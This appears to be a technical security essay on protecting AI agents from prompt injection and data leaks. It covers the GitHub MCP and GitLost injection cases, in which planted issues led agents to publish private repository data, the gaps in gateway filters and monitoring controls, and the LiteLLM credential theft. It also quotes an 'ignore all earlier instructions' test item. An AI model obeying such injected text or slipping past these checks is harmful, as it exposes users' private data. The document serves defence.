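These figures may already be out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on 9 November. But the newest models are still vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

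A low rate can also mislead when many agents read the same text. If 1,000 agents read a planted issue and each has an independent 0.1% chance of following it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, because agents that use the same model tend to fail on the same text. Still, each additional reader takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

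### One repository per session

Since p can't be reduced to zero, the most dependable defense is to reduce R. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that compares each tool call with the earlier ones and stops the agent if the call names a second repository. In the demonstration, Claude's first call named the Pacman repository, so the injection would still have succeeded, but the rule would have blocked the first attempt to open a private repository and the attacker would have gained almost nothing.

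A token limited to the Pacman repository would have the same effect. GitHub itself would enforce the limit, so it would still hold if the agent's code found a way around the gateway. Invariant Labs, which sells software for applying rules like its own, objects that token permissions are often too rigid, but that rigidity is useful here. The sample rule compares repository names, so a tool that searches the whole account without naming a repository would need a separate rule.

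The main drawback of limiting a session to one repository is that some tasks need more than one, such as an application and a library it uses. A company could allow a group of private repositories in one session without much added danger if outsiders can't write in any of them and the agent has no way to publish. Mixing public and private repositories made the demonstration possible. If the agent has long-term memory, the company also needs to keep instructions planted in one session from carrying over to the next.

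The restriction doesn't protect the one repository the agent can reach. A prompt-injected agent could still fill the Pacman project with useless pull requests or propose a harmful change to its code.

### Keeping strangers' text away from private data

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the demonstration, Willison calls the three conditions for the leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of leak. Limiting a session to the Pacman repository removes access to the private data, and filtering incoming text can remove the malicious instructions.

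GitHub's MCP server now has such a filter, called lockdown mode. According to Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode*, it hides content from the model if the person who wrote it doesn't have permission to change the repository's code. The planted issue came from a stranger without that permission, so Claude would not have received its text.

The filter has to identify trusted authors correctly, but an early version could check them using the wrong user's credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2026 flaw in which a server shared by several people ran every user's lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had logged in first.

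GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more flexible filter for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a 2026 feature that runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. The filter ranks text by its author and by whether a maintainer (someone who runs the project) has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by text from project members, then other contributors, then people with no history in the project. The administrator sets the minimum rank that the agent may see.

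A minimum of "approved", which covers project members, would have hidden the planted issue. But an agent that sorts bug reports has to read what outsiders write. GitHub Next suggests a lower minimum for such agents, one that admits regular contributors and excludes first-time accounts. An attacker could get past it by making a few honest contributions first. The system also treats everything in a private repository as approved, so a hostile email from a customer would count as approved if an employee pasted it into a private issue.

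Agentic Workflows could eventually stop the leak even after the agent has read the attacker's text. Its filter is built on information flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and to the programs that handle it. One label, for secrecy, records which private sources an agent may have read. The agent may write to a destination only if

agent's secrecy tags ⊆ destination's secrecy tags

meaning that the destination must have every secrecy tag the agent has. An agent with access to the user's private repository would carry that repository's tag. The public Pacman repository has no such tag, so the system would refuse the pull request whatever it contained. This is strict, because the agent couldn't post a harmless comment there either. But it doesn't depend on a filter recognising a salary as private.

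For now, the system tracks secrecy labels without enforcing them, and GitHub Next acknowledges that its filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

### Checking what the agent writes

Agents in automated coding pipelines often have all the access an attacker needs. According to *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on these agents, automated review agents read text from outsiders while holding a repository token, and they can run shell commands and post public comments. In the setups it covers, agents read outside contributions without waiting for a maintainer's approval.

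GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows limits the damage. The agent runs in its own container, and other containers hold the secrets. A proxy adds the key for the model provider, while a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent needs compilers and other programs on the host machine, so GitHub gives it mostly read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This hides secrets from the agent only if the covered folders include every place they are stored.

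GitHub doesn't treat hidden secrets as sufficient, and warns that a prompt-injected agent can do harm without them. The agent therefore can't write to GitHub directly. It submits proposed changes to a component called "safe outputs", which holds them until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks them in several ways:

- whether the workflow's author allowed this type of change
- whether there are too many, for example more than three pull requests in one run
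- whether the text contains secrets, unwanted web addresses or other objectionable content

These checks would have stopped the Pacman leak if the workflow's author had allowed only comments, because the agent leaked the data through a pull request. If the author had allowed pull requests, a single one with a few sentences about the user's life would probably have passed. It would have contained no credential or suspicious link, and ordinary code can't detect that the sentences came from a private file.

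A July 2026 attack on Agentic Workflows confirmed that this gap matters. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, which Noma Security discovered. The vulnerable workflow ran when someone was assigned to an issue. It read the issue's title and body, replied with a comment, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The workflow allowed the agent to post comments, and instructions in a public issue led it to include private data in a public comment.

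The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. The second explanation is more useful to an administrator because an agent that only answers public issues doesn't need to read private repositories. Without that access, the same injection could not have leaked private data. Still, GitHub allowed a combination of permissions that Invariant Labs had shown to be dangerous more than a year earlier.

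### Asking a person first

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the 2025 attack. A request to open unrelated private repositories should have looked strange to a user who had asked about issues in a game. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

In the payoff formula, approval multiplies p by the chance that the user accepts a bad request. A user who accepts nine out of ten bad requests reduces the attacker's expected payoff by only 10%. Fewer, more informative prompts would probably work better. The best time to ask is just before anything becomes public, with the exact text on screen, because the user would recognise their own salary in it. Hartman's approval tiers would come too early, before the approver could see the text.

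Anthropic has partly replaced these prompts with "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code. A classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, and the probes inspect incoming text. Anthropic tested the mode on browser tasks with 110 attack scenarios and ten attempts at each. Fable 5.1 followed the attacker's instructions at least once in 10 of the scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. However, the attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had practised against it.

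## Gateways that return only permitted fields

Limits on an agent's calls don't control how much data each permitted call returns. An agent that looks up a customer's renewal date will often receive the customer's whole record, because an API's designers rarely know which fields each caller needs. The record then enters the context window, and an attacker can use a prompt injection later in the session to request any of it. A gateway can remove the unneeded fields before the model reads the reply.

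Some replies contain secrets as well as personal data. A mail tool can return password-reset emails and login tokens, as *Trivial Trojans* (2025) points out, and a request to create an API key normally returns the new key. A broker that keeps its own credential out of the context can therefore still let another one in.

Excess data can leak without an attacker. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returned the full transaction record, and the agent also sent the auditor the card number and security code.

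Models don't reliably withhold sensitive data they have seen. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), injected instructions made banking agents reveal data they had seen during a task. The agents often withheld the password, but were more likely to reveal it when the attacker also asked for other personal details.

### A reply's route through AgentCore Gateway

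Since November 2025, customers of Amazon's AgentCore Gateway have been able to run their own code on the traffic between agents and tools. AWS calls this code an interceptor. It is a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon runs on demand. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes the messages involved. For a customer lookup, a reply would take this route:

1. The tool returns the customer's record to the gateway.
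2. The gateway sends the function the original request, along with the reply's status code, headers and body.
3. The function works out which tool and user the reply is for, and builds a new body with only the permitted fields.
4. The function returns the new body under the name "transformedGatewayResponse", and the gateway sends it to the agent.

The customer has to write the field rules as ordinary code. AgentCore also has a policy language, Cedar, for rules about who may call which tool. But a Cedar rule can't edit a reply (AWS, *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Since June 2026, these policies have also been able to use content filters to check a tool's output for sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

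The function can return different fields to different users by reading the scopes in the caller's token. The token is in the request headers, which the gateway doesn't pass to the function by default. AWS's *Configuration* warns that these headers may hold credentials, so an administrator who turns on header passing must make sure the function doesn't log them. If the function finds no token, it should return the smallest set of fields. Developers should be careful with the sample in AWS's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors*, because it looks for the token in the response headers, while the current reference shows it in the request headers.

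That sample filters a list of tools, as does an outside engineer's trial in Classmethod's *I filtered the list of tool information available in the Response Interceptor*. *Add role-based HR data agent with scope-based field redaction via AgentCore Gateway* (zubeens, 2026), a sample offered to AWS's public collection, filters fields instead. A manager, a personnel specialist and an ordinary employee send the same query, and the interceptor hides different fields from each. These examples show that the mechanism works, but they don't test whether an attacker could get around it.

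### When the filter fails

AWS's interceptor reference doesn't specify what happens to the reply if the function crashes or times out. The gateway might withhold it or send it unfiltered. An administrator should test this by installing a function that always fails before using the filter on real data. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a filter for an agent's outgoing calls that blocks the call if the filter fails, unless the operator chooses otherwise. Blocking is the safer default for customer records, although a broken filter then stops every tool behind it.

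The reference does describe several ways for data to get past a working filter:

- When a tool streams its reply, the gateway sends progress updates and log messages directly to the client without running the function.
- For services that don't use MCP, the gateway sends the original body if the function returns none. A function that tries to suppress a reply by returning nothing will release all of it.
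- Lambda accepts at most 6 MB for the request and response combined. For larger replies from these services, AWS suggests leaving the body out of the function's input, but the agent then receives the body unfiltered.

### Twelve fields in, three out

Suppose an agent writes reminders to customers whose subscriptions are about to renew. It needs each customer's name, plan and renewal date, but the company's API returns twelve fields:

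```
{
  "customer_id": "C-20418",
  "name": "Dana Reyes",
  "email": "dana@mail.example",
  "phone": "555-0142",
  "address": "18 Mill Lane, Springfield",
  "date_of_birth": "1984-03-09",
  "plan": "Team",
  "renewal_date": "2027-01-15",
  "card_last_four": "4242",
  "total_spent": 3180,
  "reset_link": "shop.example/reset/Qx793f",
  "notes": "Call after 5 pm. Going through a divorce."
}
```

The interceptor has an allowlist, a list of the fields it may pass on. The model receives only these:

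```
{
  "name": "Dana Reyes",
  "plan": "Team",
  "renewal_date": "2027-01-15"
}
```

The agent can still send the reminder without seeing the email address, because the mail tool can find the address using the customer number the agent used for the lookup.

The filter takes only a line or two of code, but the function has to find the record first. MCP tools often return a record as text, which the function must parse, and some return a second copy as structured data. If the function filters only one copy, the model still gets all twelve fields from the other.

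### When the API adds a thirteenth field

The company could instead use a blocklist, which names the nine fields to remove. Today the two lists give the same result. They differ when the API changes:

| Change to the API | Allowlist of three fields | Blocklist of nine fields |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "tax_id" | Removes it | Passes it to the model |
| Renames "email" to "contact_email" | Removes it | Passes it to the model |
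| Renames "renewal_date" to "renews_on" | Removes it, so the reminder has no date | Passes it, and the task still works |
| Puts billing details inside "plan" | Passes them, unless the rule also checks nested fields | Passes them, unless the rule also checks nested fields |

An allowlist is the better choice because its mistakes are easier to notice. Someone will report a reminder with no date, but a tax number that a blocklist missed could enter the context for months before anyone found out.

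Neither an allowlist nor a blocklist of field names is reliable if the model can write its own database queries, because a query can rename its results. A prompt-injected agent could request the date of birth under the name "plan", and an allowlist that permits "plan" would let it through. AWS's example of an insurance company includes a tool that runs such queries, but a separate service, Lake Formation, limits the rows and columns each user's query can read. A company that controls the database should set the limit there, so that the gateway never receives the excess data. Filtering at the gateway is more useful for other companies' APIs.

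### Replacing a new key with a reference

An allowlist can't simply drop a newly created key, because the agent may need to use it later. The gateway can store the key and give the model a reference to it. Suppose an agent creates a key for a reporting service, which replies:

```
{"key_name": "monthly-report", "secret": "EXAMPLE-7Kq2mZ"}
```

The interceptor saves the secret in a vault and changes the reply to:

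```
{"key_name": "monthly-report", "secret_ref": "vault/monthly-report"}
```

When the agent later sends the reference in a request, a request interceptor replaces it with the real key, but only if the request is going to the reporting service. Without this destination binding, the gateway would also fill in the key on requests to an attacker's server.

A customer could build this arrangement with AWS's interceptors, which can access secret stores and rewrite both requests and replies, though AWS doesn't give an example of it. The arrangement would also keep newly issued temporary tokens out of the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that its own proxy lets them in.

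The interceptor has to save the key before it changes the reply. If the vault is unavailable, the interceptor should withhold the key and report an error. By then the service has already created the key and may never display it again, so someone has to revoke it. An agent that retries could leave several working keys that nobody has recorded.

A gateway that adds credentials to requests can also search each reply for the exact credential it just sent. This would have caught the real key that came back in Infisical's demonstration, but it would miss a key that came back encoded.

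### Errors and logs

A filter written for successful replies may miss secrets in error messages. If a database connection fails, for example, the error might include the connection string and its password. In AWS's insurance example, the request interceptor adds temporary AWS credentials to the tool's arguments, so a tool that repeated its arguments in an error message would send those credentials back to the agent. The response interceptor should replace errors with a short code and keep the details in a protected log.

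Yan, Xu and colleagues searched the source code of 10,655 MCP servers for paths by which sensitive data could escape (*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, 2026). They flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%, and confirmed 192 of the 200 they checked by hand. The check covered only flagged servers, so it couldn't show how many leaks the search missed.

The search found 1,110 servers that printed or logged secrets, but at most 53 where sensitive data flowed into a tool's reply or an outgoing request. Some of the 53 may be harmless, since one of the paper's examples of a leak is a server sending a search company's API key in a request header, which is how many services expect clients to authenticate. In a separate audit of 414 live servers, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports token exposure in 18.

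A gateway can't prevent most of the leaks that Yan and colleagues found, because the server writes its log on its own machine. The gateway's operator does control the gateway's logs. Tuskira's open-source gateway attaches credentials and checks each tool call, and it can also carry traffic to the model. Its demonstration setup stores the text of model requests and responses, up to 1 MiB each (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI Agent Gateway*). Unless the operator turns this off with one setting, any customer data in the model's context will also be in the gateway's storage.

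### Three kinds of filter

Selecting fields by name works only when a reply has named fields. Emails, web pages and support notes need a different method, such as searching for patterns or using a second model to pick out what is relevant.

| Filter | How it decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Field selection | A list of permitted names | Passes secrets and instructions inside a permitted field |
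| Pattern-based redaction | The form of a value, such as a card number or a known key prefix | Misses values without a fixed form |
| A second model | Its judgement of what the task needs | Misses some excess data, removes some useful data, and can itself fall for a prompt injection |

As with GitGuardian's scans, pattern matching finds keys with known prefixes more easily than passwords. Personal information is even harder to find. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks for the weather near a cancer hospital. The hospital's name matches no pattern for personal data, but it suggests a diagnosis. Their filter in its standard form found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a language-analysis program raised this to 73.9% and took another 26 milliseconds.

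A second model can identify fields that a task doesn't require, but it misses some and wrongly flags some that are necessary. Lin and colleagues tested three models on data that agents had sent to outsiders, asking which fields the task had required. Each model missed between 16 and 22 of the 168 unnecessary fields and wrongly flagged between 8 and 22 of the 95 necessary ones. A majority vote among the three missed only 3 and wrongly flagged 4, but three model calls on every reply would be slow and expensive.

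It makes sense to select the permitted fields first wherever the reply has fields, then search the remaining text for known secrets. A second model is worth adding mainly for long free text that the agent has to read.

### How much unnecessary data agents pass on

Lin and colleagues ran the largest test of agents sharing excess data. They gave five agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, invented personal data and tools modelled on popular MCP servers. In each test, they asked the agent to fetch some data and send a specified part of it to someone else. They tried five prompts on each route from a data source to a recipient, and counted the route as affected if any prompt led the agent to send more than the task required.

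The agents sent unnecessary fields on 759 (32.48%) of the 2,337 routes they completed at least once, and in 26.31% of individual runs. In the messages that contained unnecessary fields, 79.57% of the fields were unnecessary.

All five programs used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results don't cover Claude or GPT models. They show that the program around the model matters, since the rate for individual runs ranged from 11.67% with Claude Code to 33.60% with Codex. The study counted data only when it reached an outsider. It didn't count a card number that entered the context and went no further, so the share of replies with unnecessary data was probably higher.

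Telling a model to protect private data reduces oversharing but doesn't eliminate it. Li and Xu gave three older models 20 everyday tasks, and between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included unnecessary private data. With explicit privacy instructions and examples, the share fell to 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for Llama 3.3. Newer models may do better, but removing a field at the gateway prevents the agent from passing it on.

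### What minimisation costs

Instructions to protect privacy also make agents worse at their tasks. *TRAP* (2026) tested 22 models on tasks that required private information and found that defences written into the prompt reduced leaks but made the models significantly less accurate. *GapLeak* (2026) found a similar trade-off for agents that browse the web.

Filters outside the agent have done better. Li and Xu's filter reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92% on 307 calls. Every rewritten call remained valid, though that doesn't prove that users got what they wanted. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) used a second model to remove injected instructions from tool data. The agent still completed 79.4% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, a drop of only 2%. With a cruder defence that limited which tools it could use, the agent completed 68.0%.

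None of these experiments tested a gateway that selects fields from replies, so its effect on task success is unmeasured. It should have almost no effect on the renewal reminders, because someone has worked out in advance which three fields the task needs. It will reduce success more for a general assistant, because nobody can predict what the assistant will be asked next. A company could give such an assistant a small default set of fields and a separate tool for requesting others, with its own permissions and log.

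Some tasks require a private value, such as a passport number for a flight booking. Removing it would break the task, but a placeholder could work like the reference to a new key. The model would pass the placeholder to the booking tool, and the gateway would fill in the number. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) compared placeholders with vaguer descriptions of the private details on 200 tasks. Helpfulness was similar, at 2.21 and 2.27 out of 3. But the vaguer descriptions left exact identifiers exposed in 12.9% of cases, close to the rate with no protection, so placeholders were the better option.

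### What permitted fields can still reveal

A field filter doesn't check whether the text in a permitted field is safe. In one test in *AgentSecBench* (2026), an agent has to summarise a support note about a failed login, and the note ends with an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions. The agent needs the note, so the filter has to let it through. Even the customer's name in the renewal example is free text, and a customer could type an instruction there. The gateway can require the renewal date to be a real date and the plan to be one the company sells, but for a name it can do little more than limit the length and characters.

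Permitted fields can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a clinic's calendar tool returns only a patient's name, a time and a room number, while a building directory lists the department in each room. Neither reply contains a diagnosis, but an agent that reads both can tell who is visiting the cancer department. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) studies a harder version, in which the agent receives the pieces in different sessions and combines them using its long-term memory.

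A gateway that checks each reply separately will allow both of the clinic's replies. To prevent the inference, it would have to keep a record of what the agent has read and refuse the second lookup. Alternatively, a second model could check the agent's final answer, as in one of that study's tests. This can keep the diagnosis from the person who receives the answer, but the agent will have inferred it by then.

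## The LiteLLM compromise: when the gateway itself is attacked

A broker or gateway that keeps secrets from a model has to store them somewhere, and attackers can target that place directly. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a popular gateway for language models. They didn't use prompt injection or otherwise trick a model, and the code would have worked just as well on a computer with no AI agent.

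### What LiteLLM holds

LiteLLM is open-source software from BerriAI that lets a business send all its requests to different model providers in one format. It forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any of about a hundred others, and needs a key for each provider. Hartman and Johnson (2026) point out in *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* that a typical installation therefore stores every provider key an organization has.

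Programmers can also use LiteLLM as a library in their own software, and some agent frameworks install it automatically. So the malicious code could reach machines that weren't running a gateway and whose owners had never heard of LiteLLM.

### From a security scanner to a stolen token

The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for vulnerabilities. Aqua hadn't fully replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, and on 19 March the group used its remaining access to publish malicious versions of Trivy. (Police in Australia arrested two alleged members in August, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).)

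LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, give three reasons why the malicious scanner did so much damage. The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent release credentials in its variables. The scanner could read those variables as easily as an agent's code can, and one of them held the token for publishing to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages.

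On 24 March the group used the token to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without going through the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway's program file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the code ran even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a look-alike domain. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that the stolen variables included OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

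### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the theft because a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written code might have gone unnoticed, which is hard to dispute.

According to LiteLLM's notice, the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The table combines PyPI's durations, counted from the first upload, with times from Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026).

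| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| 12:44 | Attackers flood the public discussion with bot comments and close it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |

The 40-minute figure can't be right if FutureSearch found the malware more than an hour after the first upload. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is also better sourced. LiteLLM does tell users to check for anything installed up to 16:00, which covers the whole period.

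PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000. Neither figure is the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, did not contain the malicious versions, so companies that used it were safe. Nobody has published how many gateways lost their keys. The case shows that criminals can get malicious code into a gateway's software, but much of what the attackers stole probably came from build machines and developers' computers.

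### What the 300 GB and 500,000 refer to

Hartman's draft for the CB4A broker gives much larger numbers. Hartman writes, without a citation, that the campaign took an estimated 300 GB of compressed credentials "affecting approximately 500,000 corporate identities".

The CyberSec Guru's blog post *THE SILENT CASCADE* (2026) uses almost the same wording and covers the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx together. It mentions a report by International Cyber Digest in connection with the 300 GB. Unit 42 attributes both figures to "sources such as vx-underground" and also applies them to the whole campaign, not to LiteLLM alone.

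The accounts also disagree about what the 500,000 figure counts. Hartman counts corporate identities, while Unit 42 refers to machines in one place and credentials in another. Fixed Intel's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI package compromised in TeamPCP supply chain attack* counts "data exfiltrations", which seems the most plausible, since one infected machine could send its secrets many times. It also mentions TeamPCP's own claim to have stolen data from hundreds of thousands of devices, so the number may have originated with the attackers.

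The stolen files are better evidence. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock matched 118,829 records from build machines in the archive to 2,488 corporate domains. Another security company, CloudSEK, linked about 434,000 files, presumably the same ones, to more than 2,500 organizations. But The Hacker News (2026) stresses that this isn't a victim count, and a company's presence in the data doesn't show that anyone used its keys. Hudson Rock attributes the files to the LiteLLM package, but CloudSEK only to the wider campaign. The AI company Mercor has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it.

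### One broker or a hundred agents

Suppose a company has a hundred agents, each with one key on its own machine, and thieves have a 2% chance of robbing any given machine in a year. If the company moves all the keys to one well-guarded broker, suppose the thieves' chance of robbing it is 0.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the two arrangements differ:

| | A hundred agents with one key each | One broker with a hundred keys |
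|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of at least one theft | 87% | 0.5% |
| Average number of keys stolen | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of losing all the keys | Practically zero | 0.5% |

The average loss is the number of keys multiplied by the chance of theft, so the broker loses fewer keys on average, however many there are, whenever it is harder to steal from than a single agent. But there is a small chance of losing every key at once, which could be far more than a hundred times as bad as losing one key if the company has to shut down while it replaces them.

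The calculation makes the hundred agents look safer than they are because it treats their risks as independent. If they all install the same malicious package, they can all lose their keys at once, and the company then has to clean a hundred machines.

It also understates the broker's risk. Attackers will put more effort into stealing a hundred keys than one, and a broker can have flaws that a single key can't, such as the account-linking errors described earlier. TeamPCP benefited from concentrated credentials throughout the campaign. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites GitGuardian's estimate that the group stole more than 10,000 credentials for each one it used to get in.

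A broker is still the better choice for most companies, because protecting one machine is much easier than protecting a hundred. A company can reduce the worst case by giving each team its own broker, though a single malicious update could still compromise all of them if they run the same software.

### Testing the usual defences

The attack involved two thefts, and a defence could work against one but not the other.

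| Defence | Theft of LiteLLM's publishing token | Theft of users' keys |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies | Would probably have prevented it | Prevented it for those who had them |
| Short-lived credentials | Would probably have prevented it, if the scanner ran separately | Would have limited it |
| Separate policy and vault processes | Not applicable, though separate build steps would have helped | Would have limited it, if on separate machines |
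| Hardware-backed keys | Would not have mattered | Would have protected signing keys, but not API keys in use |
| Decoy keys | Would not have prevented it | Would not have prevented it, but might have revealed later misuse |

Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly which version to install. It is the only defence here that was tested in the attack, since LiteLLM's official image used pinned dependencies and was unaffected. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

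A pin should include a hash of the package's contents, because an existing version label can be redirected to different code. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP redirected 76 of one component's 77 labels to malicious code. A pin also doesn't help if someone updates it to a malicious version. PyPI therefore suggests waiting before installing new releases, with three days as an example, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) suggests seven. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within three hours, so either wait would have been long enough. Waiting also delays security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions.

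Short-lived credentials would have made the publishing token much harder to steal. PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme replaces a project's permanent token with short-lived ones. LiteLLM has since adopted it and is separating its build steps. Both changes are needed because a malicious scanner that shares an environment with the release step could wait for the temporary token and copy it.

Short credential lifetimes would have reduced the damage to LiteLLM's users. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. But the group says in *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, published by ramimac, that it prioritizes credentials that are about to expire, so the thieves may just use a token that lasts several days sooner. A lifetime of minutes would hinder them more, but malware inside the broker could steal the long-lived credential used to obtain the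 tokens.

Hardware-backed keys have a similar limit. A hardware module can protect a signing key, but a model provider expects to receive the API key itself, so the broker must have a readable copy when it sends a request. A hardware-backed vault would have kept stored keys out of the files and variables that this malware searched, but code inside the broker could still have copied keys in use or asked the vault for more. The malware also looked for the file where HashiCorp Vault's command-line program saves its login token (Willison, 2026).

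Running the policy and vault functions as separate processes on one machine would have added little protection. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran in every Python process that used the affected installation, so it could have infected both. It also tried to spread between machines in Kubernetes clusters. Separate machines running different software would be a real barrier.

If one of Hartman's decoy keys had been planted in an environment variable, it would have been stolen with the real keys, and the alarm would have sounded only when someone tried to use it. That is too late to prevent a theft, but a company could learn from the alarm that thieves are using its stolen data, which it can't learn from CloudSEK's files. A decoy inside a vault is more useful because it can set off the alarm when malware reads it along with the other secrets.

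Hartman's advice on hardening the broker includes restricting its outbound connections, which would probably have worked better than decoys or hardware. A model gateway needs to reach its providers and a few internal services, so a firewall could have blocked the upload to the attackers' domain. In the Checkmarx attack, the malware's fallback was to hide stolen data in a new repository in the victim's own GitHub organization. A firewall that permitted GitHub would have let that through, but a model gateway rarely needs GitHub.

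Hartman would also remove the broker's command shell and encrypt its memory. This malware sent its data with the command-line program curl, so leaving curl off the machine would have stopped it from doing so, at least until the attackers rewrote a few lines. Memory encryption would not have helped, because the malicious code ran inside programs that could already read their own memory.

### When the broker is down

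A broker that becomes unavailable can also stop a hundred agents, even if nothing is stolen. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the whole LiteLLM package, so for several hours nobody could install even a safe version. Gateways already running could continue, but a company that needed to rebuild one from PyPI had to wait. PyPI had lifted the quarantine by 20:15 UTC, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

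A broker "fails closed" if it refuses requests whenever it can't check or record them properly. CB4A's broker issues a credential only when four components are working. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are working about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴), which means roughly 35 hours of outages a year, compared with 9 for a single component. Some other failures are milder. If only the approval service is down, low-risk requests continue, and if the identity system is down, agents can keep working until their current certificates expire.

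Failing closed is safer, but it puts pressure on whoever has to get the agents running again. The quickest fix is to paste the real key into an environment variable. Hartman rates such undocumented bypasses as a high-severity threat. The key may stay there long after the outage, and the broker can't limit or log its use. The LiteLLM malware searched environment variables for keys like this.

Hartman's alternative is an emergency procedure that two people must authorize. It expires after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. It bypasses only the decision service, so if the vault, delivery service or log fails, the improvised bypass is still the only quick option. CB4A's minimum version fails closed but omits the emergency procedure, which seems a mistake.

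A company could prepare for these outages by keeping a few emergency keys in a separate store, with narrow permissions and low spending limits, and replacing them after each use. A second copy of the broker would also shorten outages, but it would give thieves another machine to steal keys from. Whichever fallback a company uses, Hartman's advice to compare each service's logs with the broker's is worth following, because a call that appears only in the service's log came from either a thief or a bypass that someone forgot to remove.
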